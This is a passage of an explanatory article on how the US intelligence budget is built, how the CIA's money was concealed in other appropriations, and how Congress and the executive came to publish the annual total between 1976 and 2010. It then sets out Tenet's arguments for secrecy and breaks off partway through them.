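# Public release of the US intelligence budget total, and its use as a model for a state AGI project

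## How the US intelligence budget is built and where it is hidden

The US intelligence budget is the money Congress provides each year to the CIA and other federal bodies that collect and analyze information about foreign governments, armed forces and terrorist groups. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates these bodies, puts the figure for fiscal year 2025 at $101.1 billion in its *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*. (The US fiscal year runs from October through September and is named for the year in which it ends.) The government publishes that sum as two totals, one for national and one for military intelligence, and classifies almost everything beneath them. A total published without a breakdown is called a topline or aggregate figure. For most of the period since 1947, the government kept even the total secret. It released a total for fiscal 1997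 and 1998, stopped, and has published one every year since a 2007 law required it.

### What the budget covers

Eighteen organizations share the intelligence budget. Two of them, the CIA and the ODNI, belong to no department. Four large agencies are in the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025): the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets imagery; and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign militaries. The armed services also have their own intelligence branches. The remaining organizations are parts of the State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Coast Guard, and account for a small share of the spending.

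The boundaries of the intelligence budget are to some extent arbitrary, according to *Intelligence Spending* (2007), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Embassy reporting is an invaluable source on other countries, but it counts as diplomacy, so its cost is left out of the intelligence budget. If an intelligence unit works from an ordinary military base, the cost of running the base is probably left out too.

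The budget has two parts. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) pays for intelligence that serves the president and other national decision-makers, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) manages it. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) pays for intelligence that serves military needs, and an under secretary of defense manages it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a program belongs mainly to the NIP if it supports more than one department, as satellite imagery does, or if it provides a service to several intelligence agencies, as secure communications do. It belongs mainly to the MIP if it meets a need that only the Defense Department has. A reconnaissance unit that finds targets for an army division therefore falls under the MIP. The CIA and the DNI's office draw all their money from the NIP. Some other programs take money from both,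 and the Defense Department may use MIP funds to extend a system that the NIP pays for.

Older documents use other names. Until the intelligence reform of 2004, the national program was called the National Foreign Intelligence Program (NFIP). It was under the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who headed both the CIA and the intelligence agencies as a group. Military intelligence was divided between Tactical Intelligence and Related Activities (TIARA), which covered reconnaissance and targeting within each service, and, from 1994, the Joint Military Intelligence Program (JMIP), which covered work for the whole Defense Department. The department merged the two into the MIP in September 2005. By then, satellite photographs were reaching field commanders immediately, and material from the field was going back to Washington. R. James Woolsey, DCI in 1994, had called the tactical programs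 a "loose amalgamation" whose contents changed from year to year with each service's idea of what tactical intelligence was. Officials have moved programs in and out of these categories since the categories were created.

### One year's money, from request to spending

Planners in the ODNI and the Pentagon work on at least four fiscal years at once, so they start preparing each budget long before Congress sees a number. The DNI and the under secretary issue joint guidance, and program managers build their submissions to fit it. The intelligence community's chief financial officer then produces the Congressional Budget Justification Books, classified volumes that explain each national program to the two congressional intelligence committees. For fiscal 2024, the president requested $72.4 billion for the NIP and $29.3 billion for the MIP. Congress may provide more or less than the president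 requests.

Congress acts on the intelligence budget twice, first through an authorization act, which permits an agency to carry out a program and sets an amount for it, and then through an appropriation act, which supplies the money. The intelligence authorization bill comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977. Both grew out of investigations by two temporary bodies, the Church and Pike Committees, which criticized abuses by the intelligence agencies. The House committee oversees the National Intelligence Program (NIP) and shares oversight of the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) with the House Armed Services Committee. The Senate committee oversees only the NIP, and the Senate Armed Services Committee oversees the MIP.

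These committees' public bills and reports contain few intelligence figures. The dollar amounts go into a classified annex to the committee's report. Any member of Congress may read the annex, but only in the committee's offices, and a member who reveals its contents faces sanctions. In the *Declaration of George J. Tenet* (2003), a sworn statement to a federal court, the then DCI said the annexes were classified SECRET or higher.

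The National Security Act allows agencies to spend money on intelligence only if Congress has specifically authorized the spending. Congress can satisfy this rule with a single sentence. When it passed no intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2006, it put a clause in the defense appropriations act that deemed the money authorized. The agencies received much less direction than an annex would have given them.

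The defense subcommittees of the two appropriations committees set the sums for the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. They need not follow the authorizing committees. The defense appropriations act for fiscal 1993 reportedly gave intelligence significantly less than the authorization act had allowed. In some years Congress passes no regular defense appropriations act. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap measure that provides funding in the absence of a regular act, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

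Congress can then raise the sum through supplemental acts, which it passes outside the regular bills. It relied heavily on these acts after the attacks of September 11, 2001, even for the agencies' routine operations, and in 2003 the House Intelligence Committee complained that this was eroding long-term planning. For fiscal 2024 the NIP received $76.5 billion, including supplemental money, and the MIP received $29.8 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI, DOD Disclose FY24 Appropriated Budget for Intel Programs*. The NIP's total was $4.1 billion more than the president had requested, but the topline does not show which agencies got the extra money or how much of it came through supplemental acts.

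In the last stage, spending, financial officers release the money to the agencies in portions. They can also reprogram it (shift it from one purpose to another), and a midyear review may redistribute it again.

### Which amount is "the total"

A single year therefore has several defensible totals. Fiscal 2013 is a good example because automatic cuts, called sequestration, took back part of what Congress had provided. These are the ODNI's figures, with the two programs added together in the last column.

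| Fiscal 2013, $ billions | NIP | MIP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 52.6 | 19.2 | 71.8 |
| Appropriated | 52.7 | 19.2 | 71.9 |
| After sequestration | 49.0 | 18.6 | 67.6 |

Both $49.0 billion and $71.9 billion are accurate answers to how much the United States gave its intelligence agencies in 2013. The government does not publish the amount authorized, which stays in the annexes, or the amount the agencies actually spent.

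The Pentagon requested $33.6 billion for the MIP for fiscal 2026. It received $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* asks for $50.0 billion. That is 49 percent more than the previous request, which is the like-for-like comparison, and 62 percent more than the previous appropriation. The ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives an NIP request of $81.9 billion, the same as the year before.

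While the total was secret, nobody outside government could settle such questions, and officials had to assemble the total from separate parts. Tenet defined the fiscal 2002 total as the sum of the NFIP, the JMIP, TIARA and any supplemental appropriations, and noted that no single budget document presented them all.

### Where the CIA's money sits

During the Second World War, Congress openly funded the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's predecessor, through the National War Agencies Appropriation Acts. Concealment began as an administrative stopgap. In January 1946 President Truman set up a small coordinating body, the Central Intelligence Group, with people and facilities from the State, War and Navy departments and no budget of its own. Its second director, General Hoyt Vandenberg, arranged a "working fund" of allotments from the three departments. The National Security Act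 of 1947 replaced the group with the CIA but did not specify how to fund it, and the transfers continued.

The CIA Act of 1949 gave them a firm legal basis. Section 5, now in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, allows the CIA to receive any sums from other agencies that the president's budget office approves, and to spend them without the limits attached to the original appropriation. Money that Congress voted for aircraft procurement, for example, can lawfully pay for a CIA station abroad. Section 8 exempts the CIA from the ordinary rules on government spending. For "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency" purposes, the only accounting required is a certificate from the director. Since 2022, however, the director has had to notify the intelligence committees and the defense appropriators of certain novel and significant expenditures within 30 days.

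The Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) explained how the CIA's budget was hidden. Subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees agreed on a sum for the CIA in closed session. Until 1974, even their members' names were secret. The sum then went into other agencies' appropriations, and both chambers voted on the enlarged amounts. After the bills passed, the chairmen of the appropriations committees told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, how much was hidden and where. OMB approved the amount and timing of each transfer, and the money moved to the CIA through routine Treasury paperwork.

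This also falsified other agencies' accounts. The Treasury's annual statement of federal spending had an accurate grand total but no entry for the CIA or the NSA, and some of the money it listed as spent by other agencies had only passed through them. Intelligence money might be hidden under any item in the federal budget. Representative Ed Koch told the House in 1975 that he had once asked Richard Helms, while Helms was DCI, whether the CIA's money might be under Social Security. According to Koch, Helms replied that the agency had not used that one yet, but that it was not a bad idea.

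Most of the money went into defense bills. Some was once in the State Department's budget, but State was unpopular in Congress, and cuts to its funds also cut the CIA's. In 1951 one member of Congress suggested moving the CIA's money to the defense accounts. Defense bills still include intelligence money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community together. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2007 that OMB passes the CIA's and the ODNI's shares of the defense act directly to their directors, without the Pentagon's involvement. Tenet argued that the hiding places are themselves an intelligence method, which the law requires officials to protect.

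### Congress's part in the secrecy

People close to these arrangements often said that the secrecy was Congress's idea. Walter Pforzheimer, the first legislative counsel to the Central Intelligence Group and the CIA, told a Senate committee in 1992 that the agency had supported secrecy but had not been the first to ask for it: "It was the Congress who kept it secret." Government Executive's *CIA refuses to release historical budget data* (2004) reported that John McLaughlin, then acting head of the CIA, argued that lawmakers' own handling of the money since 1947 proved they meant the figures to stay hidden.

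Both men spoke from the CIA's side, and McLaughlin was defending a refusal to release old figures. Evidence from legislators is stronger. Representative Carl Vinson told the House on March 7, 1949, three months before the CIA Act became law, that the transfer power "simply legalizes" what had been going on since the agency began. He called the power the only way to conceal what an efficient intelligence service costs. The Church Committee recorded that in 1975 the House Appropriations Committee voted not to receive the CIA's figures from its own defense subcommittee.

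In these accounts, though, "Congress" usually means a few senior members who knew the numbers and wanted them kept secret. The Senate as a whole did not learn the CIA's budget even in secret session, and Koch asked for it but was not told. Most members voted on the bills without knowing what was in them.

### What the public could see

Some parts of the budget were public all along. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research published its budget request, which was $51 million for fiscal 2007. Intelligence authorization acts listed the amounts for the CIA's retirement fund, which covers staff outside the government-wide pension system, and for the Intelligence Community Management Account, which pays for the staff who support the DNI (and, before 2005, the DCI). Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, pointed out in a 2003 court filing that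 the Energy Department's intelligence appropriation was also unclassified. A House report disclosed $1.694 billion in supplemental funding for fiscal 2002. In February 2004 the Pentagon published requests of about $4.1 billion for intelligence research and $544 million for procurement, according to *Pentagon Releases Intel Budget* (2004).

A reader who added up all these figures would still have fallen far short of the total. For fiscal 2005 Congress authorized $239.4 million for the retirement fund and $310.4 million for the management account. Together these were 1.4 percent of the $39.8 billion that the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data* now lists for the national program that year. The Pentagon's figures covered research and purchases but not operating costs, and a supplemental sum is of little use without the base budget it adds to. The CIA's operations, the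 NSA and the spy satellites, which together took most of the money, had no public budget line.

The public lines were also easy to misread. *Unclassified version of FY2014 budget includes more than $1 billion for CIA* (Blinde, 2014) lists the same two items from that year's government-wide spending act, at more than half a billion dollars each. The headline figure combines both, but only the retirement fund was the CIA's. The management account belongs to the DNI.

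## How the total became public, 1976 to 2010

The first serious pressure to publish the total came in 1976, from the two committees that had investigated the intelligence agencies. The House's Pike Committee reported in February and wanted the president's budget to show a separate sum for every intelligence agency. In April, the Senate's Church Committee recommended publishing only one total a year for national intelligence, which it believed was the least the Constitution required. It left a future oversight committee to consider whether to publish more.

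Congress had already declined to adopt similar proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the previous Congress, a special Senate committee on secret documents had recommended that the defense appropriations bills include a line for each major agency, but Congress did not adopt the recommendation. On October 1, 1975, the House rejected an amendment that would have published the CIA's appropriation.

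### One vote in the Senate committee, none in the House committee

President Ford and his Director of Central Intelligence, George H. W. Bush, appealed to the Senate not to publish a total. The Senate handed the question to its new Select Committee on Intelligence, which held hearings in April 1977. In May the committee recommended, by one vote, that the Senate disclose the total appropriated for national foreign intelligence for fiscal 1978. It chose the appropriation over the authorization because the appropriation was Congress's final decision. Eight senators signed minority views against the recommendation, including Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, who later changed sides. The full Senate never acted on the recommendation.

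The House Intelligence Committee held its own hearings in January 1978. Stansfield Turner, who had succeeded Bush as DCI, was willing to accept publication of "a single inclusive budget figure," but the committee unanimously found no persuasive reason why disclosing any of the amounts would be in the public interest. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to publish, so a figure could stay secret even if its release would do no harm.

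Neither chamber took the matter further. During the rest of the Carter administration, Congress was busy trying, unsuccessfully, to write a legal charter for all the intelligence agencies. The Reagan administration was expanding those agencies and showed little interest in publishing what they cost.

### Congress states an opinion, 1991–1992

The question came back at the end of the Cold War, in 1991, when Senator Howard Metzenbaum, an Ohio Democrat, persuaded the Senate Intelligence Committee to put a binding requirement into its authorization bill. The committee's Democratic chairman, David Boren, and its Republican vice chairman, Frank Murkowski, supported him. The bill would have made public the total the president requested, the total Congress authorized, and the total the agencies obligated, or legally committed themselves to pay. The committee left out the appropriation, the one figure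 it had wanted to publish in 1977. The money was spread over so many line items that the committee doubted anyone could add it up in time for the final report on the bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a year's delay, and the House bill had no disclosure provision. The two chambers' conference committee settled on a nonbinding "sense of Congress" statement that the government should disclose the totals requested, authorized and spent every year from 1993 onward, "in an appropriate manner." Congress enacted the same statement again in 1992.

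George H. W. Bush, now president, still opposed disclosure. When he signed the 1991 act, he said its funding levels were classified and should remain so. Robert Gates, his nominee for DCI, had told the Senate that September that he personally had no problem with releasing the total, though he thought the decision was the president's. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the administration's opposition may have been an important reason the negotiators dropped the binding version.

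### The floor votes, 1993–1997

Supporters of disclosure hoped for more from President Clinton, who took office in January 1993, and Metzenbaum wrote to him in February. But Clinton's first DCI, R. James Woolsey, told the House Intelligence Committee in March that he was skeptical of releasing the total, mainly because he expected debate over it to force the release of the details behind it. In October the president's budget office told the Senate that the administration opposed any change.

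Over the next four years, members of both chambers kept forcing votes on the question.

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 4, 1993 | House | Frank: publish totals requested, authorized and spent | 169–264 |
| Nov. 10, 1993 | Senate | Metzenbaum: repeat the nonbinding statement | 52–48 |
| July 19, 1994 | House | Glickman: publish totals requested and spent | 194–221 |
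| Sept. 13, 1995 | House | Frank: publish totals requested and authorized | 154–271 |
| May 22, 1996 | House | Conyers: publish totals requested and appropriated | 176–248 |
| June 19, 1997 | Senate | Torricelli: publish totals requested and appropriated | 43–56 |
| July 9, 1997 | House | Conyers: publish totals requested and appropriated | 192–237 |

In 1993 the debate over publishing the total was partly about the size of the budget. Many House members who voted for Representative Barney Frank's amendment also voted to cut intelligence spending. Metzenbaum told the Senate he expected publication to lead to cuts, and saw nothing wrong with that if the public thought the sum too high. The prospect of cuts gave members who wanted to protect the budget a reason to keep the total secret, whatever they thought about the risk from foreign spies.

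The Senate had twice accepted the nonbinding statement without controversy. This time John Warner, the new Republican vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, fought it. A motion to set Metzenbaum's amendment aside failed 49–51, and the amendment then passed by four votes. In the conference committee, the House negotiators refused to accept it because the House had just rejected Frank's amendment. They offered a "sense of the Senate" clause, which would express only the Senate's view, but the Senate's negotiators split evenly on the offer and gave up the provision.

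Moynihan had by then introduced and soon withdrawn his own amendment to require an unclassified total for national and tactical intelligence. In late November a group of senior members of Congress, including Speaker Thomas Foley and Senate Majority Leader George Mitchell, wrote to Clinton urging him to allow disclosure. Clinton replied in December that he had opposed disclosure because he thought it would do more harm than good, but that he had asked his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, to look at the question again.

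The House came closest to approving disclosure in July 1994, when an amendment sponsored by Dan Glickman failed by 27 votes. Glickman chaired the House Intelligence Committee, which had unanimously opposed disclosure in 1978. The total became public in 1994 anyway. Representative John Conyers of Michigan later told the House that the defense appropriators had accidentally disclosed it, with a breakdown by agency. Republicans won control of the House in November 1994, and the next disclosure amendment, in September 1995, received 40 fewer votes than Glickman's.

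### President and Congress each wait for the other

Congress had meanwhile set up a commission to review the intelligence agencies. It became known as the Aspin-Brown Commission after its successive chairmen, the former defense secretaries Les Aspin and Harold Brown. On March 1, 1996, the commission recommended that the president or someone he designated disclose two figures at the start of each year's budget cycle: the total appropriated for the current year and the total requested for the next. Both figures were to cover military as well as national intelligence, and the commission wanted no further disclosures.

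Clinton responded on April 23. The White House said he was persuaded that publishing the annual total would not harm intelligence activities. He authorized Congress to publish the total when it approved the final version of the appropriations bill, but did not publish it himself.

Congress did not take up the offer. When Conyers proposed an amendment in May to carry out the commission's recommendation, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, Larry Combest of Texas, replied that the commission had assigned disclosure to the president, who could call a news conference and announce the number whenever he liked. Combest said Clinton was "looking for congressional cover," according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Conyers*. Norm Dicks of Washington, who had served on the commission, spoke for the amendment and noted that the current DCI, John Deutch, also supported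 disclosure. The amendment failed by 72 votes. The Senate had put a similar requirement into its authorization bill that year, but its negotiators dropped it in conference with the House.

The Senate changed its position on June 19, 1997, when it rejected by 13 votes an amendment to require the president to submit the two totals in unclassified form with each budget. Robert Torricelli of New Jersey offered the amendment, and his cosponsors included a Republican, Arlen Specter, and the Intelligence Committee's Democratic vice chairman, Bob Kerrey. The committee's chairman, Richard Shelby of Alabama, opposed it with a version of Combest's argument. According to the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Shelby said that every president since Truman had had the power to release the number, and that Clinton or an earlier president would already have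 done so if it were wise.

Conyers tried again in the House on July 9, with a letter of support from Turner, the former DCI. He also argued that members' right to read the secret figures meant little in practice, because only four of them had done so, according to the Congressional Record's *House Debate on Intelligence Budget Disclosure* (1997). The other half of the debating time belonged to Porter Goss of Florida, the committee's new chairman, who had sat on the Aspin-Brown Commission when it recommended disclosure. Conyers gained 16 votes on the year before and still lost by 45. (The Congressional Research Service describes the Senate vote as following the House vote, but the dates it gives show that the Senate voted first.)

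By the summer of 1997, the president had endorsed publishing the total but wanted Congress to do it, while the opponents in Congress said he should publish it himself.

### The lawsuit and the 1997 and 1998 releases

The Federation of American Scientists ended the standoff by suing the CIA. It had asked the agency for the fiscal 1997 total under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency withholds them, and the CIA had refused. The Federation's lawyer was Kate Martin of the Center for National Security Studies, a civil liberties group.

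An agency can withhold properly classified records under FOIA, but the president's own order on classification allowed officials to classify information only if they expected its release to damage national security. Clinton's White House had said publicly that releasing the budget total would do no harm. On October 15, 1997, the day its defense was due, the CIA released the figure instead of defending its refusal, according to Government Executive's *CIA Declassifies Budget*. The Federation's Steven Aftergood said the CIA had been in a legal bind and had no real choice.

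That may overstate how strong the case was. In a later suit over a fiscal 1999 figure, the Federation relied on the same White House statement, and a federal judge found that the statement did not settle the matter for a different year. The CIA might have won in 1997 if it had fought the suit, but it would have had to argue in court that disclosure was harmful, about 18 months after the president had announced that it was not.

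George Tenet, now DCI, announced that Congress had appropriated $26.6 billion for intelligence and intelligence-related activities in fiscal 1997, covering both national and military programs. In the CIA's *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget* (1997), Tenet said the president would have preferred to act together with Congress, but the lawsuit prevented this. He also said the CIA would consider releasing later totals only after determining whether the trends they showed could cause harm, and that it would not release figures for individual agencies or programs.

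The Federation of American Scientists (1997) called this the first official acknowledgment of the size of US intelligence spending since the Second World War, and noted that both chambers of Congress had opposed it. Aftergood said the number had not been a well-kept secret. However, in April 1997 Representative David Minge, a supporter of Conyers's bill, had written to colleagues that the budget was widely believed to exceed $30 billion, at least $3.4 billion more than the official figure.

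Aftergood requested the fiscal 1998 total, and on March 20, 1998, Tenet released that as well, at $26.7 billion. This time the fiscal year was only half over. Tenet stated that he had determined the release would not harm national security or intelligence sources and methods (the people and techniques the agencies use to gather information).

Tenet released no more totals. By December 1998 he had refused to disclose the appropriation for fiscal 1999. He said a third consecutive figure would give foreign governments too much information about trends, a reason for withholding figures that he had reserved in his first announcement. On October 21, 1998, Congress had passed a large supplemental appropriations act that reportedly contained substantial extra money for intelligence. The Congressional Research Service reported that some observers speculated Tenet did not want to have to discuss it.

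The evidence for this is the timing, and it is thin. The suspicion also fits Tenet's own explanation fairly well. The totals for 1997 and 1998 differed by only $100 million, so together they revealed almost no trend. A sudden rise in 1999 would have been the first one the public could see. Tenet may also have been reacting to growing demands. By then, outsiders had sued for the amount the president requested as well as the amount Congress appropriated.

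### From the 9/11 Commission to the 2007 law

The September 11 attacks made disclosure politically easier to support. In the early 1990s, many people saw a vote for disclosure as a vote to cut the intelligence budget. After 2001, hardly anyone in Congress wanted to spend less on intelligence, so a member could support publishing the total without seeming to favor cuts.

Tenet, who stayed on as DCI under President George W. Bush, nevertheless told a federal court in April 2003 that disclosing the total would cause "serious damage" to the United States. In 2004 his acting successor, McLaughlin, still defended keeping half-century-old figures secret. These sworn statements by the heads of US intelligence are good evidence of the Bush administration's position before the law changed.

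In its July 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president had set up to investigate the attacks, recommended that the government stop keeping secret the overall amounts appropriated for national intelligence "and to its component agencies." It also recommended that Congress pass a separate appropriations act for intelligence. The disclosure proposal went well beyond that of the Aspin-Brown Commission, which had ruled out figures for individual agencies. But it was narrower than Tenet's two totals in that it left out the military programs he had included.

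The Senate took up part of this in its intelligence reform bill that autumn. The bill would have required the president to disclose the total requested for the NIP, and Congress to disclose the totals it authorized and appropriated. It did not require figures for the agencies. On October 4, 2004, the Senate voted 55 to 37 to set aside a senator's amendment that would have removed the requirement. In effect, this was the Senate's first vote in favor of a binding disclosure rule since it passed its 1996 bill. The House version had no such provision, and the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of DNI, became law that December without one.

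The Senate Intelligence Committee put the same three totals into its authorization bill in 2006, and added a requirement that the DNI study whether to publish a figure for each of the 16 agencies then in the intelligence community. Congress passed no intelligence authorization act that year. The committee tried again with an identical provision in January 2007.

The following month, the Congressional Research Service reported that the strongest opposition was in the House, among members who believed that publishing the budget would eventually expose sources and methods. It also raised practical objections to the Senate's text. Publishing the NIP total by itself could mislead the public about the scale of US intelligence, because national and military programs work closely together. The total would have to include supplemental money, which officials might then have to justify in public more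 fully than they would like. Publication might also lead to a separate appropriations bill for intelligence, which would make it harder to move money between intelligence and the rest of defense.

The requirement finally became law as part of a different bill. After Democrats won both chambers in the 2006 elections, the new House gave the number H.R. 1 to a bill to carry out the 9/11 Commission's remaining recommendations. The final version covered visa rules, airport arrivals and a privacy board, among other subjects. The requirement, Section 601 in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 110–53* (2007), takes up less than half a page. A president who objected to the section could have stopped it only by vetoing the whole act, including its many measures against terrorism.

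Bush signed the act on August 3, 2007. *Statement by President Bush* (2007) presented it as building on his administration's progress in protecting Americans since the attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Discloses National Intelligence Program Budget* says the intelligence agencies had strongly resisted disclosure. The Federation was not a neutral source, because it had spent a decade suing those agencies, but its account is consistent with what Tenet and McLaughlin had sworn in court.

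### The text of section 601

Section 601(a) requires the DNI to disclose to the public the "aggregate amount of funds appropriated by Congress" for the NIP for each fiscal year, starting with fiscal 2007. The disclosure is due within 30 days after the fiscal year ends, so the deadline is October 30.

The DNI must publish the total, which avoids the old argument about whether Congress or the president should go first. The section requires only one number, with no breakdown by agency or purpose, and does not cover the amount authorized or spent. It does not specify the form of the disclosure, so a short press release is enough.

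By the time the number comes out, the year's money has been available for 12 months and Congress should have settled the next year's budget, so members cannot use the figure to debate the bill it describes. But a total compiled after the year ends can include every supplemental act, and officials have time to do the addition, which the Senate committee had thought too slow in 1991. The wording leaves unclear how to count money that Congress provides and later takes back, as with the automatic cuts of 2013.

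Subsection (b) allows the president to waive or postpone the disclosure for any year from fiscal 2009 on. To do this, the president must send the two congressional intelligence committees two statements by the same October deadline. The first must be unclassified and say that disclosure for that year would damage national security. The second must give detailed reasons, and the president may classify it.

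The president does not need the committees' agreement, and the section gives them no way to overrule a waiver. It also does not require anyone to publish the unclassified statement, although people would notice if no number appeared at the end of October. The main restraint is that each waiver covers only one year, so a president who wanted to make the total permanently secret again would have to declare every autumn that disclosing it was dangerous.

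Because of the starting date, the Bush administration had no legal way to avoid disclosure, which its officials had sworn would do serious damage. The totals for 2007 and 2008 came due while Bush was in office, and no waiver was available for those two years. The total for 2009 was not due until nine months after he had left.

Subsection (c) defines the NIP by reference to the National Security Act of 1947. The section therefore does not cover the MIP.

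Section 601 enacted only part of the 9/11 Commission's recommendation on declassifying the intelligence budget, although the ODNI describes it as enacting the recommendation. The commission had also asked for the agencies' totals to be made public and for a separate appropriations act, and Congress included neither.

### The first release and the 2010 amendment

The DNI published the first figure under the new law in the fall of 2007, reporting that Congress had appropriated $43.5 billion for the NIP for fiscal year 2007. That is 63 percent more than the $26.7 billion for 1998, but the difference understates the growth in spending because only the 1998 figure included military intelligence. The ODNI now lists another $20.0 billion for the MIP in 2007, which brings the total to $63.5 billion, well over twice the 1998 amount.

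Outsiders did not know the second number when the first came out. On October 30, 2007, Walter Pincus of the *Washington Post* reported that the year's spying was said to cost $50 billion.

Congress extended the requirement in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010), which became law on October 7, 2010. Section 364 of the act rewrote section 601, which is now section 3306 of title 50 of the U.S. Code.

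| | 2007 text | Text since October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| NIP total requested | No duty to disclose | The president discloses it when submitting the budget |
| NIP total appropriated | The DNI discloses it within 30 days after the fiscal year ends | Same |
| Waiver | From fiscal 2009, for the appropriated total | For either total, in any year |

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a president who wants to withhold the request must send the committees the same two statements as before, but must do so when submitting the budget.

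The new duty first applied in February 2011, when the government disclosed a request of $55.0 billion for fiscal 2012. This filled the main gap in the 2007 text, because the public can now debate the figure while Congress can still change it. The Pentagon released its first MIP request a year later, though neither version of section 601 required it to.

The amended law provides for publishing almost the same two figures that the Aspin-Brown Commission recommended in 1996. The commission wanted the current year's appropriation published with the new request at the start of the budget cycle, so that readers could compare the two at once. Under the law, that appropriation does not come out until about eight months after the request.

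## The case for keeping the total secret

Tenet made the fullest public case against publishing the total in a declaration he signed on March 19, 2003, after Aftergood asked for the amount appropriated for fiscal 2002. He argued that the government could withhold the figure under FOIA because it was properly classified and because its release could reveal sources and methods.

Tenet classified the figure as SECRET, the level for information whose release could cause "serious damage." In an earlier declaration, in December 1998, he had classified the president's budget request for fiscal 1999 as CONFIDENTIAL, the lowest level, which requires only that release could cause damage. In both cases he gave the court further reasons in a classified declaration, so the public arguments are only part of his case. An intelligence official who had read a second declaration in the earlier case told the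 Federation's newsletter, Secrecy & Government Bulletin, that it strengthened the CIA's position but was "still a judgment call."

### The border of the jigsaw

Tenet argued that foreign governments could learn secrets by combining the total with what their intelligence services already knew, not by reading them directly from the total. He compared that existing knowledge to a jigsaw puzzle. In the CIA's *Reply in Support of Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed in June 1999, the government's lawyers accepted that "in a vacuum" a single total might not let anyone work out the parts of a complex budget, but they too were concerned about what foreign services already knew.

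1. Foreign services already have pieces of information about US intelligence spending. They got some from public sources and some by spying, and some of the pieces are wrong.
2. Without an official total, these services cannot tell whether they have all the pieces or have put them together correctly.
3. The total gives them the border of the puzzle, so they can test different ways of fitting the pieces inside it.
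4. Publishing the total would therefore help them build an accurate picture of US intelligence activities, even though the total alone shows none of them.

A foreign intelligence service might have two estimates of the budget, $28 billion and $35 billion, that differ because they assume different spending on satellites. If the government published a total of $28 billion, the service would know which assumption to trust. Tenet made the same point about the estimates then circulating on the internet, and attached one from a public website to show how easily anyone could get them.

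In 1998 he had said that a new piece of information could cause harm by making the picture easier to recognize, even if the picture remained incomplete. He later added that a hostile government could analyze the budget and pass its findings to a terrorist group such as al-Qaeda, which could not have done the analysis itself.

Tenet told the court in 1998 that the CIA's own analysts studied other governments' intelligence spending in the same way, and that he expected foreign services to do no less. This makes it credible that foreign services would want the figure. But Tenet did not say publicly whether the CIA had ever learned anything important from a total alone, rather than from figures for an agency or a program. The jigsaw argument works only if foreign services have enough accurate pieces, with known costs, to tell good estimates from bad ones by using the total.

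Tenet also argued that keeping the amounts secret made it possible to be more open about everything else. He said the officials who set up the system in 1947 had faced a "paradox."

1. A foreign service learns most about a program when it knows both what the program is for and what it costs.
2. Congress and the agencies want to discuss the purposes of intelligence in public, including its failures.
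3. They can do so safely only if the amounts stay secret.
4. Keeping the total secret therefore allows a fuller public debate about what intelligence agencies should do.

The CIA's lawyers called this the central reason the government was reluctant to release budget figures. They also used it to answer the objection that officials already said a great deal in public about intelligence priorities, arguing that officials said so much because the amounts were secret.

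Tenet gave his own testimony as an example. In October 2002 he told a televised congressional hearing that counterterrorism had made up nearly 10 percent of the CIA's budget request for fiscal 2002. He also said that after the September 11 attacks the CIA had tripled the number of officers in its Counterterrorist Center and quadrupled the center's budget. He later told the court that these facts were pieces of the puzzle and that he had released them expecting the total to stay secret.

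The example is weaker than Tenet suggested. The 10 percent was a share of the CIA's request, so to turn it into dollars a foreign analyst would need the CIA's budget, which the total for all the intelligence agencies does not reveal. The third premise is plausible for the cost of a particular program, but much less obviously true for the total.

### Tracing a change to a program

Two or more totals show how spending has changed. Tenet next argued that a foreign intelligence service could use the change to learn about particular programs.

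1. Foreign services know or suspect that certain US intelligence programs exist.
2. When the total rises or falls sharply, a few programs account for most of the change.
3. By comparing the change with their other information, foreign services can work out which programs those are.
4. They can then plan and budget for countermeasures, and an expensive collection system may lose some or all of its value.
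5. Publishing the total year after year could therefore damage the programs it pays for.

Tenet did not state the second premise, but the argument depends on it. If hundreds of programs each grew a little, a large rise in the total would not reveal any particular one.

According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of disclosure sometimes cited the U-2 spy plane and the first reconnaissance satellites. The CIA developed the U-2 in the 1950s to photograph the Soviet Union from heights that Soviet fighters could not reach. If the Soviet government had seen US intelligence spending jump while the plane was in development, it might have started looking for the cause, and that early warning could have shortened the time the plane was useful.

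Stansfield Turner told the Senate in 1977 that the intelligence budget had shown no "conspicuous bumps" in the previous ten years. This is useful evidence about that decade, but the U-2 and the first satellites were already in service when it began, so we can't infer from it whether their development would have shown up in the total.

In 1983, the House Intelligence Committee gave a reason for treating this risk as more serious in intelligence than in the rest of defense, calling intelligence activities and capabilities "inherently fragile."

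1. A country that learns of a new weapon usually needs years to develop something that can counter it.
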